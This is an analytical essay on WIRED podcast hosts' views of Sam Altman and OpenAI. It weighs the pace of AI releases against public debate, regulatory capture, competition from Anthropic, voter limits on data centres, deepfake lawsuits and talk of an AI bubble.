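Even for 2024, "productivity tools" was a short list of AI's benefits, and it left out medicine. Goode brought up medicine in WIRED's November 2025 episode *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*. She and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, had each had a parent in intensive care, and both thought AI could help there. A listener who expects AI to improve treatment for the dying will accept more harm from it than one who expects only productivity tools.

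### Why Calore called Altman "avoidant"

The hosts reported that Altman says society should decide democratically what AI is for, and that he invites people to debate it. In his sharpest criticism, Calore said that Altman meanwhile moves too fast for the debate to matter, and called this "avoidant".

The argument depends on the public acting more slowly than companies. People have to notice a problem, argue about it, persuade politicians and wait for a rule, which can take years, and a company can release a product in the meantime. Once hundreds of millions of people use it, a rule against it would take away something they already have, so people debate how to live with it instead.

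Altman does talk about harm. In July 2025 he spoke with the comedian Theo Von for an hour and a half at OpenAI's headquarters, and Fortune (2025) reported that he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI while offering a hopeful vision. Calore's charge makes more sense as a claim that Altman discusses harms but doesn't let that delay anything.

OpenAI's record in 2025 mostly supports that claim. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, within seven months the company unveiled its GPT-5 model, launched the viral AI video app Sora, and announced an enormous building programme with partners including Nvidia, Samsung and Oracle. Sora came out less than a year after Calore put deepfakes on his list.

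Still, Altman does not entirely control the pace. If OpenAI waited for a public decision and its rivals did not, people would get much the same products from those rivals. A chief executive who believes this can sincerely want a debate and still refuse to slow down. The obvious remedy is a rule that binds all the companies, and Altman has called for a regulator.

### The trouble with a regulator Altman wants

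The standard objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. Suppose a government required a licence for powerful models, and getting one took months of testing and a large legal department. OpenAI could afford that, but a start-up with thirty employees might not. The rule would protect OpenAI from competition while appearing to restrain it. Officials would also need advice from experts, many of whom work for the companies being regulated.

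This is a good reason to read OpenAI's proposals closely, but not to reject regulation. A rule can help both a large company and the public. Drug companies and patients both benefit, for example, when the law keeps untested medicines off the market. Without a regulator, the decisions stay with the chief executives, and the hosts had just said they did not trust the most prominent one. The value of a rule depends on its details, such as whether it applies only to the largest models and whether people outside the industry help to write it.

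### Could anyone take the position from him?

Schiffer then pointed out that Altman already held the position, whether or not they trusted him. OpenAI's board had tried to remove him and failed. Goode replied that early leaders can be displaced. The history of technology supports her; BlackBerry, for example, lost its early lead in smartphones. Calore called what they were hoping for "corrective forces".

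The phrase is vague enough to cover both rivals, who can take a company's customers, and courts, voters and regulators, who have the very different power to tell a company what it may not do.

Goode was soon proved right about rivals. In October 2025 a share deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion and made it the world's most valuable private company, according to Reveal. By November 2026 Anthropic was going public at a reported $1.5 trillion, according to WIRED's *Why Is Everything Breaking?* (2026), well above the $852 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI earlier that year. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, so the strongest challenge came from the kind of departure that had worried Schiffer. In mid-2026 WIRED's hosts also discussed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, as a rival to the American models.

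Schiffer's point still holds. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 70 per cent between October 2025 and June 2026 with Altman in charge, and he came through Musk's lawsuit. Another company had also become very powerful, and he had lost first place, at least in investors' eyes, but he had more money behind him than when the hosts discussed him.

Competition among a few rich companies does not give the public control over any of them. Customers who dislike OpenAI's conduct can switch to another chatbot, which puts some pressure on the company, but switching won't bring back a job lost to AI. Competition could even worsen the problem Calore complained about, the pace of AI, because a close rival gives a company a strong excuse not to wait.

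Going public by selling shares on the stock market does little to change this either, because shareholders generally vote in proportion to what they own, and most people own little or nothing. Before its listing, Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to WIRED's episode notes of October 2026. That would spread some of the wealth, but it would not necessarily give the public a say in what the company builds.

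### What voters and courts can reach

Voters have exercised real power over one item on Calore's list, the energy and water that AI needs. In the American elections of November 2026, they chose restrictions in 39 of 40 ballot measures on data centres, by WIRED's count. Musk's political fund spent more than $400 million on the same elections and largely failed to get the results he wanted. This is modest evidence against the gloomiest view of capture, that the industry's money always wins. But regulators' detailed rules attract much less attention than elections, so companies may find them easier to influence.

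Data centres are unusually easy for local voters to oppose because each one needs a site, and the neighbours notice the noise and the electricity bills. Residents can block the site or send the developers to another county, but the same vote doesn't let them decide whether a chatbot may imitate a living artist or when OpenAI should release its next model.

People harmed by deepfakes have turned to the courts. In October 2026, WIRED reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who campaigns for victims of online abuse, was taking Musk's company xAI to court. She had become a victim herself during the scandal over deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm and perhaps change its product, but it starts after the damage, which fits Calore's complaint that society always responds late.

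Her case also bears on a forecast from the December 2024 discussion that deepfakes would become indistinguishable from the real thing within a couple of years. That period has now passed. Sora's popularity and the Grok scandal show that the tools have spread, but not how often people can tell a fake from a genuine recording. That probably depends on the material, since a ten-second clip only has to fool someone scrolling on a phone, while a long video of a politician has to fool colleagues who know where she was that day.

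The forecast may not matter very much for victims like Asato, because an abusive fake can humiliate its target even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Calore was right to put deepfakes on his list whether or not the forecast has come true. Better detection would leave much of that harm in place, but it would help more against fraud and political deception, which work only if somebody believes the fake.

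### Did Calore believe the industry would correct itself?

Calore closed the discussion with a line about an industry that will self-correct, which he may well have meant ironically. Taken literally, it conflicts with what he had just argued, because a company that pursues profit without facing its harms has little reason to correct itself, and one that moves faster than public debate gives outsiders little chance to correct it. Self-correction by definition excludes pressure from outside the industry, which "corrective forces" could include.

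Calore's later episodes offer some support for both readings. In September 2025 he discussed OpenAI again in WIRED's *Move Aside, Chatbots*, with his colleagues Kylie Robison and Will Knight, after Knight reported that the company was hiring researchers to work on humanoid robots. Asked for a favourite robot film, Calore chose *RoboCop* and called it "very prescient" about the "corporatization of America's public services", which suggests he does not expect companies to police themselves.

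In the same episode he asked what OpenAI wanted from robots apart from winning the race to AGI. Knight answered that GPT-5 had "kind of flopped" and that OpenAI, like others, was looking for the next big thing. The company had closed its earlier robotics work in 2021 and was returning to a field that already included Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Unitree, a Chinese firm that Knight called the biggest maker of humanoids. Goode's point about early leaders applies in reverse here, since OpenAI was trying to catch up in robotics. Jobs also came up again when Robison remarked that Amazon's robots would not unionise, which Calore called a "very good point".

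Two months later, in the episode on a possible AI bubble, Calore called himself "the optimist on the show". The guest, the writer Brian Merchant, had applied a test devised by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, scholars who studied past technology booms. They look for uncertainty about how an invention will make money, companies that depend on it entirely, inexperienced investors, and a shared story about the future. They gave AI eight out of eight, the highest score for a bubble. Calore replied that the internet had kept growing after the dotcom crash, and he tried to imagine that AI scored only a six and that someone could still turn it around.

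He was optimistic that the technology would survive, but less generous about the companies' promises. When an industry promises limitless potential, he said, "you just don't have to define what your goal is". This resembles his earlier charge against Altman, because nobody can hold a company to a goal it has not defined. Merchant had just given an example. When asked in OpenAI's early days how the company would make money, Altman had answered, apparently in earnest, that it would build AGI and then ask the AGI how.

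Calore also asked what the public stood to lose from companies growing so large if most of the money was moving privately among firms and investors. Merchant answered that the public was already involved. The chipmaker Nvidia alone made up about 8 per cent of the stock market, a figure that surprised Calore, and people with pensions could own part of the data-centre boom without knowing it. If the boom collapsed, Merchant thought, the government might buy stakes in AI companies, as it had done with the chipmaker Intel. Taxpayers would then own part of the industry through a rescue, but ownership alone would not give them a say in what the companies built. A year later WIRED published an interview about AI and data centres with Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, under the title "Our Risk, Their Reward".

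This makes the ironic reading of Calore's closing line more likely, though not certain. He seems to believe that AI will last and may turn out well, but to doubt that the companies will achieve a good outcome by themselves.

Calore did not host the podcast's main trial episodes in 2026. Schiffer hosted *Musk v. Altman Kicks Off, DOJ Guts Voting Rights Unit* on 30 April with Brian Barrett and Leah Feiger, two other WIRED editors, and the same three hosted the 14 May episode on the trial's final week. The opinions in those episodes are theirs, and of the three, only Schiffer had also taken part in the December 2024 discussion.
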